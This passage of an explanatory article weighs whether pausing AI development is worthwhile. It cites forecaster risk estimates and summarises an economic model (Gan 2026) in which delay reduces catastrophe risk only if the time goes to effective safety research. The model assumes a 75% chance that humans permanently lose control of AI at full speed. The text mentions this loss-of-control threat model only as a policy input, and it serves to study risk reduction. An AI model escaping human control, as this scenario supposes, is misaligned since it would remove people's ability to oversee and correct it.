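| Tournament experts | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | About 1% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.008% | About 2% |

(The tournament figures cover extinction only. They are also rough, because medians for separate risks don't add up neatly.)

The three groups disagree greatly about the danger, but by all their estimates a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made AI even 2% less likely to cause a catastrophe. A person who thinks AI is fairly safe usually thinks the same of other technologies, so in their view waiting adds little risk. The calculation assumes that people would use the year well, and it leaves out the ordinary benefits of AI, such as cures for people who would die during the delay.

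The economist Gan (2026) examines that assumption in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which models the proposals to slow AI that appeared in 2026, including those of Anthropic's chief executive and of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a company's AI poses a state risk for each month it is in use and a "step" risk, a kind of transition risk, each time the company makes it more capable. Slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged, so it makes people safer only if they use the extra time for safety research that works.

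Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they illustrate the problem and don't estimate the actual risk. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outclassing top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. The aim is to keep the risk near 1% a month and finish no more than a year behind that schedule, in case a rival catches up. Without further safety research, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous. Meeting the limit means halving the danger almost six times, and each halving takes about three months even if the company uses all its computing power for safety research.

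One solution is to do only safety research at first and then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after a year's wait the company can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. In Gan's main example, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research achieved nothing, the same delay would leave the risk above 75%, because people would spend an extra year living with a dangerous system.

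Much therefore depends on how effectively safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. A government that set a limit on risk and a deadline might be unable to meet both.

A pause could also change what other people do. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* warns against assuming that nothing else changes when a technology is paused, and gives the example of campaigns against nuclear power, which led to more use of coal. By contrast, *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulating nuclear power probably slowed American growth, but that other industries kept growing and the following 45 years were hardly catastrophic. Both accounts can be true. With AI, a less careful company or country might keep working during a pause, and could undo the benefit of the pause if it took the lead.

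*Bootstrapping to viatopia* suggests starting with a one-month pause, which the leading country could probably take without losing its lead, and extending it if that looks worthwhile. In Gan's example, a month is too short to halve the danger even once. But researchers could use the month to start measuring how much protection their work provides, and in Gan's model, better evidence about that makes safety easier to guarantee.
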